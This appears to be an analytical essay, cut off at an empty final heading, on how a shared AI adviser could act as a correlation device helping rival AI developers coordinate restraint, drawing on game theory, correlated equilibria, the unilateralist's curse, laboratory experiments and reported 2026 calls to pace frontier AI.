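# A shared AI adviser as a correlation device for coordinated restraint

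## Rivals who need restraint and share an adviser

Coordinated restraint is the problem of getting rivals to hold back from a dangerous step when each would be safer if all held back but none wants to be the only one that does. States face it in arms control, and companies face it in any race where being careful takes time. The usual remedies are treaties, inspections and penalties, which need an outside power or at least a credible way to punish. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, offers a weaker tool that needs neither, called a correlation device. This is a source of signals, with known probabilities, that players can base their actions on. A traffic light, for example, can't stop a car, but a driver who sees red has enough reason to brake because she expects the crossing traffic to have green.

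An AI model that several rivals consult could work as a correlation device. Suppose two AI developers could each let their newest model run the training of its successor with little human review. This would put a company ahead but might also produce a system that nobody can control. Before deciding, the managers of each company ask the same AI model what to do, and each company knows that the other is asking too.

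The model's answer then gives a company an estimate of how dangerous the step is. It is also evidence about the rival, whose managers have probably just read much the same thing. A company advised to hold back has some reason to expect its rival to hold back too, which may be the reassurance it was missing. If the answer is instead that the risk is acceptable, the company has just as much reason to expect its rival to go ahead, so one error in the model's estimate could lead both to abandon restraint at once. Restraint would be self-enforcing if each company kept to it out of its own interest, without anyone compelling it. Whether an adviser can bring that about depends first on what the companies stand to gain and lose.

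### Three games of restraint

A game consists of players, the actions open to each, and numerical payoffs that measure how good each outcome is for each player. Here the players are the two developers, and each can restrain or proceed. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, in which no player can gain by changing only its own choice. An action is strictly dominated if some other action gives the player a higher payoff whatever the rivals do.

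Three sets of payoffs cover most of what people mean by a race. Each pair gives a developer's own payoff first and its rival's second. The numbers are comparable only within a row.

| Game | Both restrain | Proceed alone | Restrain alone | Both proceed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2, 2 | 3, 0 | 0, 3 | 1, 1 |
| Stag hunt | 9, 9 | 8, 0 | 0, 8 | 7, 7 |
| Chicken | 7, 7 | 9, 3 | 3, 9 | 0, 0 |

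In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival restrains gets 3 by proceeding and 2 by restraining. If the rival proceeds, the developer gets 1 by proceeding and 0 by restraining. Restraint is strictly dominated, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to proceed, although both would be better off if both restrained. Forecasting the rival's behavior doesn't help, because even if an adviser proved that the rival would restrain, the best reply would still be to proceed. Mutual restraint would require different payoffs or repeated play.

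The stag hunt is named after a story in Rousseau in which hunters can bring down a stag only together, while each can catch a hare alone. The numbers in the table come from the game theorist Robert Aumann, who used them in 1990 to ask whether agreements enforce themselves. Both restraining is now a Nash equilibrium, since a developer that abandons restraint while the other keeps to it sees its payoff drop from 9 to 8. Both proceeding is also an equilibrium, since a developer that restrains alone drops from 7 to 0. In *The Stag Hunt*, the philosopher Brian Skyrms points out that, unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the rational choice depends on what a player believes the other will do.

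Let p be the probability a developer assigns to its rival restraining. Restraining yields 9p on average, and proceeding yields 8p + 7(1 − p), or 7 + p. Restraint does at least as well only if 9p ≥ 7 + p, which means p must be at least 7/8. A developer that is 80 percent sure of its rival should still proceed (7.8 against 7.2), and one that is 90 percent sure should restrain (8.1 against 7.9). A fairly small shift in confidence can therefore change which choice is better, which makes the stag hunt the most promising case for an adviser. The confidence required also rises quickly with the number of rivals. If three rivals must all restrain, and each decides independently, a developer needs to be about 96 percent sure of each one.

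Aumann argued that rivals in this game cannot raise one another's confidence by promising to restrain, because the promise carries no information. Even a developer that intends to proceed wants its rival to restrain, since it gets 8 if the rival restrains and 7 if the rival does not. A developer will therefore make the promise whatever it plans to do.

Clark, Kay and Sefton (1997), in *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?*, tested the objection with 160 volunteers at the University of Manchester, who played ten rounds against a different opponent each time. The risky joint action paid each player 1,000 points if both took it, and a player who took it alone got nothing. In one version of the game, the safe action paid 800 whatever the other person did, so nobody planning to play safe had a reason to mislead. In the other, it paid 900 if the opponent took the risky action and 700 if not,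 so a player planning to play safe did have a reason to mislead. The payoffs in this second version also give a threshold of 7/8. Before choosing, both players announced their intentions. When both announced the joint action, pairs carried it out 137 times out of 148 in the first version and 32 times out of 130 in the second.

The stakes were a few pounds and the players were strangers, so the exact rates will not transfer to companies. But the drop from 93 to 25 percent is hard to attribute to anything except the incentive to mislead, because people in the two versions behaved almost identically without announcements. Announcements helped a little even in the second version, raising the rate at which pairs reached the joint outcome from 5.5 to 18.5 percent. An adviser's recommendation has an advantage over a promise because it does not come from the rival. Aumann had shown much earlier that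 signals from a third source can support patterns of play, which he called correlated equilibria, that the players could not reach by choosing independently.

In chicken, reassurance backfires, because a developer that becomes confident its rival will restrain will proceed. If the rival restrains with probability p, restraining yields an expected payoff of 7p + 3(1 − p) and proceeding yields 9p, so restraint is better only if p is less than 3/5. In each of the two equilibria without randomization, one developer proceeds and the other restrains, and the two will disagree about which should do which. There is also an equilibrium in which each restrains at random with probability 3/5. Both then proceed 16 percent of the time, and each receives a payoff of zero when that happens.

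Two real developers are often unsure which of these games they are playing, and outsiders may be unsure too. One test is to ask what a developer would do if it were certain that its rival had stopped. If it would stop too, the game is a stag hunt. If it would continue, the game depends on what it would do if it were certain that its rival would continue. The game is chicken if the developer would then stop, and a prisoner's dilemma if it would still continue.

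### Why anyone would want restraint

All three tables rank joint restraint above a joint rush. One argument for that ranking comes from the philosophers Toby Ord, in *The Precipice* (2020), and William MacAskill, in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Both describe a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, once reasonably safe from catastrophe, would postpone irreversible choices while it works out what sort of future it wants. MacAskill doubts that this will happen in full and treats it as an ideal to approximate. Even an approximation is fragile, because any one party able to take an irreversible step can end the reflection for everyone.

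That party need not be selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group in which every member cares only about the common good and any member can take some step alone. Each forms an estimate of the step's value, equal to the true value V plus an independent random error, and acts if the estimate is positive. Suppose V is negative, so that nobody should act. If F(x) is the probability that an error falls below x, one member correctly holds back with probability F(−V), and all N members do so with probability F(−V) raised to the power N. The chance that somebody acts is therefore

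P = 1 − F(−V)^N.

With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1 and a true value of −1, a single agent wrongly takes the step about 16 percent of the time. The chance that at least one agent does so is 29 percent with two agents and 58 percent with five. Nobody in the model is biased, but the step happens too often because the most optimistic agent decides, and the highest of many estimates tends to be too high. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In one of their historical cases, perhaps four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb and kept it secret until the staff of the magazine *The Progressive* worked it out and published it because they believed secrecy did more harm.

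The unilateralist's curse is weaker if the agents understand their position. Each agent can estimate the step's value assuming that all the others have judged it a bad idea, because its own decision matters only in that case, and can therefore demand stronger evidence before acting. In one version of the model, Bostrom and colleagues find that two such agents should each act only when their own estimate exceeds 0.54, and four only when it exceeds 1. The reply *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* objects that people still talk as if the curse afflicted all agents, however well they reason. The curse can also stop good projects. If a project needs everyone's consent, the most pessimistic member can block it, so the argument does not justify delay in general.

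The curse adds a second way for restraint between the two developers to fail. In the games, restraint fails because of what the developers want, but under the curse it can fail even when they want the same thing, because one of them misjudges the danger. Bostrom and colleagues' first remedy is for the parties to share data and reasoning. A common adviser would partly do this, but it would also replace several independent errors with one that everybody shares.

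### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

AI companies argued publicly about restraint throughout the second half of 2026. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies, those building the most capable models, signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that describes each company and country as under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They included the chief executive of Anthropic and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". Common knowledge, in the strict sense, means that everyone knows a thing, everyone knows that everyone knows it,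 and so on without end. A public list of names from rival companies is a sensible way to create it, but this list makes known that many people see a need and gives little indication of what any company will do.

The heads of the laboratories followed on September 12. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) called for slower improvement of AI capabilities. Under his plan, his company, Anthropic, would admit outside evaluators at once, companies in democracies would then agree on limits, and governments would try to bring in authoritarian states. *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had all endorsed the essay's direction within nine hours. A few days later, ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta opposed a coordinated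 slowdown.

Aumann's objection applies to those endorsements. A laboratory that planned to race would also be glad to see its competitors slow down, so it would lose nothing by agreeing with Amodei on social media. David Sacks, a former Trump official, made a similar point when he dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down voluntarily and said that otherwise the whole thing was a bid for regulatory capture. Sacks and others also argued that a slowdown would let adversaries catch up. Amodei had already conceded that if American companies slowed by more than their lead over Chinese ones, the Chinese projects would pull ahead. This worry is about the payoff in the table for restraining alone.

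The federal government did not pursue a common limit. On September 29, President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Mascellino (2026) describes the accord as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) summarizes its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

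On November 30 Amodei announced that Anthropic had unilaterally delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable. *真希望谷歌把他们碾碎* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic also began trialing a rule that bars a new frontier model from contributing to research on more capable successors for 14 days after its training, and that OpenAI responded within hours by proposing two safety principles for the whole industry.

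Rivals learn more from a delay than from an endorsement, because a company that delays gives something up. Amodei called six weeks substantial in a field where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is also hard to reconcile with the view that the race is a plain prisoner's dilemma, in which nobody would restrain first. Perhaps Anthropic's payoffs are different, or perhaps six weeks is short enough to accept and says little about whether the company would accept six months. Investors did not obviously punish the company. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) notes that its shares closed 15.9 percent higher that day.

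By December 8, Anthropic and OpenAI were disclosing data on how fast their models were improving, as Euronews' *Can OpenAI and Anthropic agree on when to slow down AI?* (2026) reported. They disagreed on the unit of measurement and, according to Digital Journal's *OpenAI and Anthropic unveil AI speedometers but no brakes* (2026), on the threshold at which to brake. The companies dealt with each other through essays, posts and an accord signed at the White House, and no shared AI adviser was involved. An adviser that both consulted could supply a common unit and threshold, if each company had reason to follow its advice and to expect the other to do the same.

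## How a device that only recommends can change what rivals do

An adviser that both developers consult does not change their payoffs, since it cannot fine a developer that proceeds or compensate one that restrains. It can only affect what each expects the other to do, but that is sometimes enough to change what they do. *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies* (Aumann, 1974) introduced the idea that became correlated equilibrium, and *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality* (Aumann, 1987) gave the simpler definition that follows.

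### The obedience constraints

A correlation device randomly draws one combination of actions, such as "A proceeds and B restrains", with probabilities that both developers know. It tells each developer only that developer's part of the combination. Each developer is then free to follow the recommendation or ignore it.

A developer's own advice is also evidence about its rival's advice. Suppose developer A hears "restrain". From the known probabilities, A can work out how likely it is that B heard the same thing. It can then compare what it would get on average by restraining and by proceeding, assuming that B follows its own advice. A has reason to obey if restraining does at least as well. For any player, any action s that the device might recommend and any alternative t, the obedience constraint is

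Σ p(s, x) × [u(s, x) − u(t, x)] ≥ 0.

Here x runs over the actions the device might recommend to the rival, p(s, x) is the probability that it recommends s to the player and x to the rival, and u is the player's payoff. A correlated equilibrium is a set of probabilities that satisfies this constraint for every player, every s and every t. With two players and two actions each, there are four constraints.

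Every Nash equilibrium is a correlated equilibrium in which the device draws each player's advice independently. Tossing a coin to choose between two Nash equilibria also produces a correlated equilibrium, and a traffic light works roughly this way. Aumann discovered that some devices do better than any such coin toss.

A real adviser would produce a long risk assessment, perhaps with several scenarios, rather than a one-word recommendation. Forges and Ray (2024), in *Subjectivity and correlation in randomized strategies*, a survey named after Aumann's article, explain why the theory can ignore the difference. If a developer is willing to restrain after reading any one of several reports, it is also willing to restrain when it knows only that one of them has arrived. Bare recommendations can therefore support every pattern of play that elaborate signals can.

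### What the best device achieves in chicken

In chicken, each developer wants to proceed only if the other restrains. Suppose the device recommends joint restraint with probability r, "A proceeds and B restrains" with probability a, the reverse with probability b, and "both proceed" with probability z. The payoffs in the earlier table give the following constraints for A.

- If A hears "restrain", obeying is worth 7r + 3b and proceeding is worth 9r. A obeys if 3b ≥ 2r.
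- If A hears "proceed", obeying is worth 9a and restraining is worth 7a + 3z. A obeys if 2a ≥ 3z.

B's constraints are the same with a and b swapped.

Aumann's device never recommends a joint rush and draws each of the other three outcomes with probability 1/3. A developer that hears "proceed" knows that its rival heard "restrain", so it obeys and gets 9 instead of 7. A developer that hears "restrain" knows only that its rival is equally likely to restrain or proceed. Obeying is worth 5 on average and proceeding is worth 4.5, so it obeys. Each developer then averages (9 + 3 + 7)/3, or 6 1/3. Randomizing independently would give each 5.4, and a coin toss to decide who proceeds would give each 6.

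The device works because a developer advised to restrain does not know what its rival was advised to do. If it learned that its rival had also been advised to restrain, it would proceed, so publicly announcing the recommendations could not have the same effect.

A device can do slightly better than this. A symmetric device gives both developers the same odds, so a = b. Recommending a joint rush lowers everyone's payoff, so the best symmetric device has z = 0 and r = 1 − 2a. Each developer's average payoff is then 9a + 3a + 7(1 − 2a), or 7 − 2a. This rises as a falls, but the first constraint requires 3a ≥ 2(1 − 2a), so a cannot go below 2/7. At that limit each developer gets 6 3/7. *Correlated Equilibria, Good and Bad* (Duffy and Feltovich, 2010) reports an experiment with exactly these payoffs and gives the same figure as the highest symmetric payoff in any correlated equilibrium.

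The best device recommends joint restraint only 3/7 of the time, or about 43 percent. Favoring one developer would not raise that number. The probabilities a and b must each be at least 2r/3, and all the probabilities together cannot add up to more than 1, so r cannot exceed 3/7 in any correlated equilibrium of this game.

When the two developers randomize independently, both restrain 36 percent of the time, exactly one proceeds 48 percent of the time, and both proceed 16 percent of the time. The best device eliminates the last outcome and scales up the other two in proportion until they add to 100 percent, so both restrain 3/7 of the time. The device helps only by preventing both developers from proceeding at once, which is valuable if that is much worse than one proceeding alone. It helps less if the harm comes as soon as anyone proceeds, because someone still does so 57 percent of the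 time, compared with 64 percent without the device.

How often a device can recommend joint restraint depends on two quantities. Let T be the temptation, meaning what a developer gains by proceeding when its rival restrains (here 9 − 7 = 2). Let C be what a developer gains by restraining when its rival proceeds (here 3 − 0 = 3). A formula that Forges and Ray report for games of this type implies that the best symmetric device recommends joint restraint with probability C/(C + 2T), provided that joint restraint gives the highest total payoff. The device can therefore recommend joint restraint more often when a joint rush is worse. If each developer's payoff from a joint rush were −27 instead of 0, C would be 30 and the device could recommend joint restraint 88 percent of the time. But two developers randomizing independently would also both restrain about 88 percent of the time, because fear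 of a joint rush would already produce nearly all the restraint.

Bad advice can satisfy the obedience constraints. For example, a device that recommends a joint rush 1/4 of the time and each one-sided outcome 3/8 of the time satisfies them, but it gives each developer an expected payoff of 4.5, less than they would get by randomizing independently. Each developer obeys only because it expects the other to obey.

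### The prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt

In a prisoner's dilemma that the developers play once, an adviser that only recommends cannot produce restraint, however accurate it is and however much they trust it. Restraint is strictly dominated, and no correlated equilibrium includes a strictly dominated action. If action t strictly dominates action s, then u(s, x) − u(t, x) is negative for every x. If the adviser ever recommends s, at least one of the weights p(s, x) is positive and none is negative, so the sum in the obedience constraint is negative and the constraint fails. The only correlated equilibrium is therefore for both developers to proceed.

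Aumann illustrates the point with a version in which each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the cooperator gets 0. The players could toss a fair coin to decide who exploits whom, and each would then average 3, which is more than mutual cooperation gives them. The arrangement fails because the loser of the toss gets 0 by accepting the result and 1 by defecting.

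An adviser could still change what rivals in this position do if the game repeats, if they let the adviser act for them, or if its estimate of the danger convinces them that their payoffs are different from what they had assumed.

Correlation also adds nothing in some games that look more promising. Forges and Ray cite a 1996 result by Liu that when firms choose how much to produce, in a standard model with linear demand and constant costs, the only correlated equilibrium is the ordinary Nash equilibrium. Neyman extended this result to a large class of games in 1997. Developers choosing how fast to go, rather than whether to take a single step, may be playing a game closer to Liu's than to chicken.

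The stag hunt has the opposite problem, because too many devices qualify. With the payoffs from the earlier table, a developer that hears "restrain" obeys if r ≥ 7b, and one that hears "proceed" obeys if 7z ≥ a. Both conditions hold for a device that always recommends restraint, one that always recommends proceeding, and any lottery between the two. Each developer gets 9 if the device always recommends restraint and 7 if it always recommends proceeding, but the theory does not predict which device rivals will end up with.

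An adviser that always says "restrain" also tells the developers only what they could have predicted. It can help only by drawing their attention to one equilibrium and giving each a reason to think that the other is focusing on it too. Duffy and Feltovich point out that ignoring the advice is always an equilibrium as well, because a developer that expects its rival to disregard the adviser may as well do the same. A developer that hears "restrain" still needs to be at least 7/8 sure that its rival will restrain. The adviser has to produce that confidence, which promises failed to do in Clark, Kay and Sefton's experiment. The obedience constraints don't establish it, because they cover only the case in which everyone else obeys.

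### More than two rivals

Several companies are developing frontier AI, and a correlation device has more opportunities to improve on a Nash equilibrium when there are more players. Rudov, Sandomirskiy and Yariv (2026), in *Extreme Equilibria*, study when some correlated equilibrium improves on a given Nash equilibrium. Their demanding test requires an improvement to exist for essentially any goal, such as raising total payoff or the chance of one particular outcome. In almost all games, a Nash equilibrium passes this test if and only if at least three players randomize.

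When each player has two actions, the proof is mostly counting. The obedience constraints are linear, so the correlated equilibria of a game form a many-dimensional solid with flat faces and corners. A goal that is linear in the probabilities reaches its maximum at a corner. With n players there are 2n obedience constraints, so a corner can give positive probability to at most 2n + 1 combinations of actions. If all n players randomize independently, all 2^n combinations have positive probability. With three players there are 8 combinations and a corner allows at most 7, so their equilibrium is not a corner and another correlated equilibrium does better. With two players there are only 4 combinations and a corner allows 5, so the argument doesn't work.

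Two players can still benefit from a device. In a version of chicken that Rudov and colleagues take from Aumann, the players' total payoff is 4 when they randomize independently and 16/3 when a device picks among three outcomes with equal probability. The independent equilibrium fails the strict test only because it is the best equilibrium for certain odd goals, such as making both players choose the same action as often as possible, even if that action leads to the collision.

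The chance that everybody restrains is a linear goal, so the theorem applies to it. If three or more developers are each randomizing, some correlated equilibrium will normally make joint restraint more likely, but the theorem does not establish by how much. The better equilibrium might also be another Nash equilibrium with less randomness, which needs no device. Some players may not gain. Rudov and colleagues can guarantee gains for everyone only if enough players randomize, though the number required grows slowly, with the logarithm of the total number of players. The result does not apply to a prisoner's dilemma, where nobody randomizes.

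### Rational players and the common prior

In Aumann's interpretation, the probabilities in an equilibrium describe rivals' uncertainty about one another. A developer does not decide at random whether to start a training run, but its competitors can only guess what it has decided. Aumann argued from this interpretation that rational players will arrive at a correlated equilibrium even if nobody builds a device.

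Aumann's model starts with a list of possible states of the world. Each state specifies everything anyone might be uncertain about, including each player's action. Every player begins with a prior, which is a set of probabilities over the states. The player then learns something that rules out some states and takes the action with the highest expected payoff given those that remain. He assumes that every player is rational in this sense in every state and that all share the same prior. It follows that the probabilities of their actions form a correlated equilibrium.

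The proof averages over all the situations in which a developer restrains. In each one, restraining was at least as good as proceeding, given what the developer knew at the time, so it must also be at least as good on average across them. That average condition, with probabilities taken from the common prior, is the obedience constraint. News reports, leaks and hunches therefore have the same combined effect as a device.

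The limits in the previous sections therefore apply to rational developers with a common prior, whatever information or advice they receive. In the chicken game above, such developers can both show restraint at most 3/7 of the time. A shared adviser may help them reach that maximum.

The common prior is the assumption that critics dispute. Aumann's defense is that people with different information may reasonably hold different probabilities, but people who have always received the same information have no rational basis for disagreeing. He also showed that if each player may use a different prior, the resulting concept, subjective correlated equilibrium, rules out very little. In one of his examples, one player wins whatever the other loses, yet both expect to win 3. In any two-player game without weakly dominated actions (those that never do better than some alternative and sometimes do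 worse), there is a subjective correlated equilibrium in which each player expects nearly the highest payoff in the game. In chicken, two developers could therefore each proceed, nearly certain that the other will restrain.

In *Rationalizability and Correlated Equilibria*, Brandenburger and Dekel (1987) reached a similar result by assuming only that the players' rationality is common knowledge. They obtained a refined form of the subjective equilibrium, not Aumann's stronger one. The result for the prisoner's dilemma still holds, since a strictly dominated action is a mistake whatever a player believes.

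*A Comment on Aumann's Bayesian View* (Gul, 1998) criticizes the model itself. Aumann had written that equilibrium was an unavoidable consequence of the Bayesian view, in which a rational person attaches probabilities to everything uncertain. Gul considered two ways to understand the states of the world. In the first, they record what each player now believes about the game and about the other players' beliefs. The players then never held a prior at an earlier moment, so it is meaningless to say that their priors agreed. In the second, the players did hold a prior at an earlier moment. Gul replied that this version is not Bayesian and that it requires players to hold beliefs about their own future actions, which he found problematic.

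Gul's objection undermines the claim that rational rivals must end up in a correlated equilibrium, but it is much weaker against the claim that a device can lead them to one. Duffy and Feltovich suggest that a mediator can create the common prior by announcing the probabilities before drawing any advice. They take the idea from the economist Roger Myerson, whose mediator can be a person or a machine.

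An AI model is such a machine, except that nobody announces the probability that it will recommend restraint to both rivals. Each company would have to estimate that probability, and their estimates could differ. Consulting the same model might still bring the estimates closer together, because it moves the companies toward the situation in Aumann's defense, where everyone has the same information.

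Rivals might also develop shared expectations through experience. Forges and Ray describe a simple learning rule from Hart and Mas-Colell, called regret matching, in which players shift toward actions that would have served them better in the past. If everyone uses it, the long-run frequencies of their actions approach the set of correlated equilibria, even without a common prior. But this convergence takes many rounds, and rivals facing an irreversible step may get only one.

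### Whether people obey

Duffy and Feltovich tested private advice on 192 people, mostly undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Each played the chicken game above for 40 rounds against changing opponents, with advice in 20 of the rounds. The experimenters read out the probabilities behind the advice and quizzed people to check their understanding. They told everyone that following the advice was optional and never suggested that doing so would benefit them. Each person received one of four kinds of advice.

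| Advice | Recommends joint restraint | Recommends that one proceed | Recommends a joint rush | Average payoff if all obey | Followed, all 20 rounds | Followed, last 5 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 33% | 67% | 0% | 6.33 | 73.3% | 76.2% |
| Nash | 0% | 100% | 0% | 6.00 | 67.2% | 70.0% |
| Bad | 0% | 80% | 20% | 4.80 | 54.1% | 52.9% |
| Very good | 80% | 20% | 0% | 6.80 | 59.9% | 50.8% |

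The good, Nash and bad devices are all correlated equilibria, but the "very good" device is not, because a player it tells to restrain does better by proceeding. That player can infer that the opponent was also told to restrain with probability 8/9, so the expected payoff is 8 from proceeding and about 6.6 from restraining. Duffy and Feltovich included this device to test whether people would follow any advice if they expected high payoffs from it or thought following it would please the experimenter.

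People who ignored the advice and randomized as the independent equilibrium predicts would have matched it by chance 48 to 58 percent of the time, depending on the device. Compared with that baseline, good and Nash advice had a clear effect, while very good and bad advice had little. People followed the very good device's advice to restrain about 75 percent of the time in the first five rounds but only a little over half the time in the last five, apparently because they had noticed that they could earn more by disobeying. Bad advice had little effect even though it satisfied the obedience constraints, which is mildly reassuring for anyone worried that a shared adviser could lead rivals into a harmful equilibrium.

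Good advice did not increase joint restraint. Both players restrained in 34 percent of pairings without advice and in 28 percent with good advice. The device giving good advice recommends joint restraint only a third of the time, so full obedience would not have raised that figure above 33 percent. Full obedience would have eliminated collisions, but they fell only from 16 to 14 percent of pairings, because both players followed their advice in just 53 percent of pairings. Average payoffs rose only slightly, from 5.39 to 5.44.

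When some people ignore the advice, others also have less incentive to follow it. In the good and Nash groups, people who followed the advice more often earned more. In the bad group, following the advice is in theory the better choice as long as others follow it, but so many people ignored it that following it brought no overall advantage.

An earlier experiment by Cason and Sharma (2007), which Duffy and Feltovich describe, suggests that players disobey advice partly because they doubt the other player will follow it. They also used a chicken game, and their players followed private advice about 80 percent of the time. Payoffs were well above what independent randomizing would have given, though below the prediction for full obedience. When people played against a computer program that always obeyed, they generally followed the advice more often. The device was the best symmetric one for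 that game, so a player told to "restrain" expected 21 points from either action. In theory, disobeying that advice did not lower the player's expected payoff, so a designer who wants reliable restraint should probably accept a slightly lower payoff to give players a stronger incentive to obey.

In more recent work, which Forges and Ray summarize, Bone and colleagues tested whether people's willingness to follow advice depends on which action the adviser recommends. They set the payoffs so that obeying was worth the same for either recommendation. People followed advice to take the more cautious action 75 percent of the time and the aggressive one 65 percent of the time. Duffy and Feltovich found no such gap with their good advice, so a general tendency toward caution is plausible but not established.

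All these rates are below the 7/8 that the stag hunt requires. The comparison is rough because the experiments used chicken, where a player who obeys "restrain" risks letting the opponent take the larger prize. Obedience might well be higher in a game where everyone prefers joint restraint to any other outcome. The players were students with a few dollars at stake. Companies with analysts would probably calculate more carefully, which could make them more willing to follow advice that satisfies the constraints and quicker to abandon advice that doesn't.

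In *(Re-) Inventing the Traffic Light*, Anufriev, Duffy and colleagues (2024) asked 100 undergraduates at the University of California, Irvine, to design devices that advised pairs of robot players. The robots would obey only if obeying was in their own interest. The students set the probabilities of the recommendations by coloring the two halves of 24 balls red or blue. A device earned nothing if a robot rejected any of its recommendations. Otherwise, its value rose with the average payoff of the robot that did worse. Each student had five attempts at each of five games and learned after every attempt whether the robots had obeyed.

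Most students did well when the fair and efficient outcome was compatible with the robots' incentives. In a game with two equilibria that favored different players, 79 percent found the best device, which picks between them at random. Chicken was harder, and on the first attempt the most common design in both versions recommended joint restraint every time, which the robots rejected. By the fifth attempt, 93 percent of students in one version and 96 percent in the other had found some correlated equilibrium, but only 18 and 30 percent had found the best one. By then, their average device recommended joint restraint less often than the robots would have accepted.

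The students had the most trouble with the prisoner's dilemma. The only device that the robots would obey recommended mutual defection every time, and just 37 percent of the students found it. After five attempts, the average device still recommended mutual defection only about half the time, and many students kept recommending cooperation to players that could never gain from it. Sympathy for the players is unlikely to explain this, since they were robots and the students lost money by it. The people who decide what an AI adviser should recommend could easily make the same mistake, especially if they believe in restraint themselves.

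## When everyone gets the same advice and when each gets different advice

In Aumann's device for chicken, each developer receives a message that the other does not see. A real adviser may be much more open. It might publish one risk assessment for everyone, or give two companies the same answer to the same question. This openness makes restraint harder in chicken but easier in a stag hunt.

### What a public signal can reach

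Suppose the adviser posts one message, and both developers know that both have read it. Neither then has any private information to act on. If neither can gain by changing only its own choice, their choices form a Nash equilibrium of the original game, whatever the message. A public signal can therefore only select among Nash equilibria, and overall play is an average of those equilibria, weighted by how often each message appears.

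In chicken, the developers' payoffs add up to 12 in the two equilibria where only one proceeds and to 10.8 in the equilibrium where both randomize. A public signal that treats them alike can therefore give each at most 6, which a public coin toss between the first two equilibria achieves. The best private device gives each 6 3/7.

In chicken, a public adviser cannot make joint restraint more common than it would be if the developers randomized with no adviser. Both restrain 36 percent of the time when they randomize and never in the other two equilibria, and a public signal can only average the three. A public coin toss can still prevent both from proceeding at once, because it always picks exactly one to proceed. If that is the only danger, the coin toss removes it as completely as the best private device does.

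The extra gain from secrecy is also hard to find in the laboratory. The "Nash" advice in Duffy and Feltovich's experiment always told one player to proceed and the other to restrain, so each could work out the other's advice, as with a public coin toss. Average payoffs were 5.65 with this advice and 5.44 with the "good" private advice, which in theory should have done better. Collisions occurred in 11 percent of pairings with Nash advice and 14 percent with good advice. The differences in payoff were too small to be statistically reliable, so the experiment does not show that either kind of advice is better. People followed Nash advice to restrain 78 percent of the time but followed Nash advice to proceed only 57 percent of the time, perhaps because they doubted that the other player would give way.

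### Advice that leaks

Suppose that developer A secretly finds a way to see B's advice under Aumann's device, with its three equally likely outcomes. When both are told to restrain, A now proceeds and gets 9 instead of 7. A's average payoff rises from 6 1/3 to 7, and B's falls to 5. B can't do better even if it discovers the leak, because A will proceed whenever B is told to restrain, and B prefers 3 to 0. The device was fair before the leak, but now A gets the better outcome two times out of three and the developers never both restrain.

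If both developers look in secret, and each assumes the other is still obeying, both proceed whenever the adviser recommends restraint to both. They collide a third of the time and average 4 each, less than the 5.4 they would get by ignoring the adviser and randomizing.

A developer could easily find out its rival's advice if the adviser were an ordinary AI model that anyone can query. It could type in the question its rival has probably asked and read the answer. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) describes the extreme case, in which two users enter the same input into the same deterministic algorithm and get identical outputs. In that case, a developer that could reproduce its rival's question exactly would know its rival's advice for certain.

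A developer doesn't need to be certain that its rival will restrain. In chicken, proceeding is the better choice once the chance of that exceeds 3/5. Under Aumann's device, a developer that hears "restrain" puts the chance at 1/2. If it then reruns the model with its guess at the rival's question, and the rerun also gives "restrain", the chance rises to the rerun's accuracy. A rerun that is right more than 60 percent of the time is therefore enough to make proceeding the better choice. Under the best device, which yields 6 3/7, a developer told to restrain already puts the chance at exactly 3/5, so any rerun that does better than guessing can make it proceed. A designer who expects leaks would have to leave a safety margin by recommending joint restraint less often.

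A better protection is a random draw that the adviser makes once for both developers and keeps secret. Rerunning the rival's question would then reveal nothing about the original draw. The service has to recognize that the two questions concern the same decision, make one draw for both, remember it, and give each side only its own part, which requires more than two separate conversations with a model. It should also explain its advice as little as possible, because justifying restraint on the grounds that the rival is likely to go first discloses the rival's advice.

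Being able to see others' advice can also hurt a player. *Notes on Correlated Equilibrium* (Modica, 2024) describes a three-player game in which a coin toss tells two of the players which of two matching pairs of actions to take. The third player, who doesn't see the coin, chooses a compromise action that suits either pair, and everyone gets 2. If the third player could see the coin, it would be tempted to switch to an action that gives it 3. The other two would expect this and change their own play, and the game would fall back to its ordinary Nash equilibria, in which the third player gets 0. Someone deciding alone can ignore unwanted information, but in a game the other players still react to the fact that a player has it. In a game like this one, a company would gain from proving to its rivals that it cannot reconstruct their advice.

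### Why a stag hunt needs only one message

This secrecy is unnecessary in a stag hunt. A developer becomes more willing to show restraint when it learns that its rival was told to do the same, because joint restraint is the best outcome for both. If a developer reruns the model and confirms what its rival was told, that does no harm and may even help.

Private messages would be a handicap, because a developer that sees only its own advice doesn't know what its rival was told or whether the rival will comply. A public message removes the first doubt but not the second, which is the kind of doubt Aumann's argument about promises concerns.

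### Promises from players and advice from outsiders

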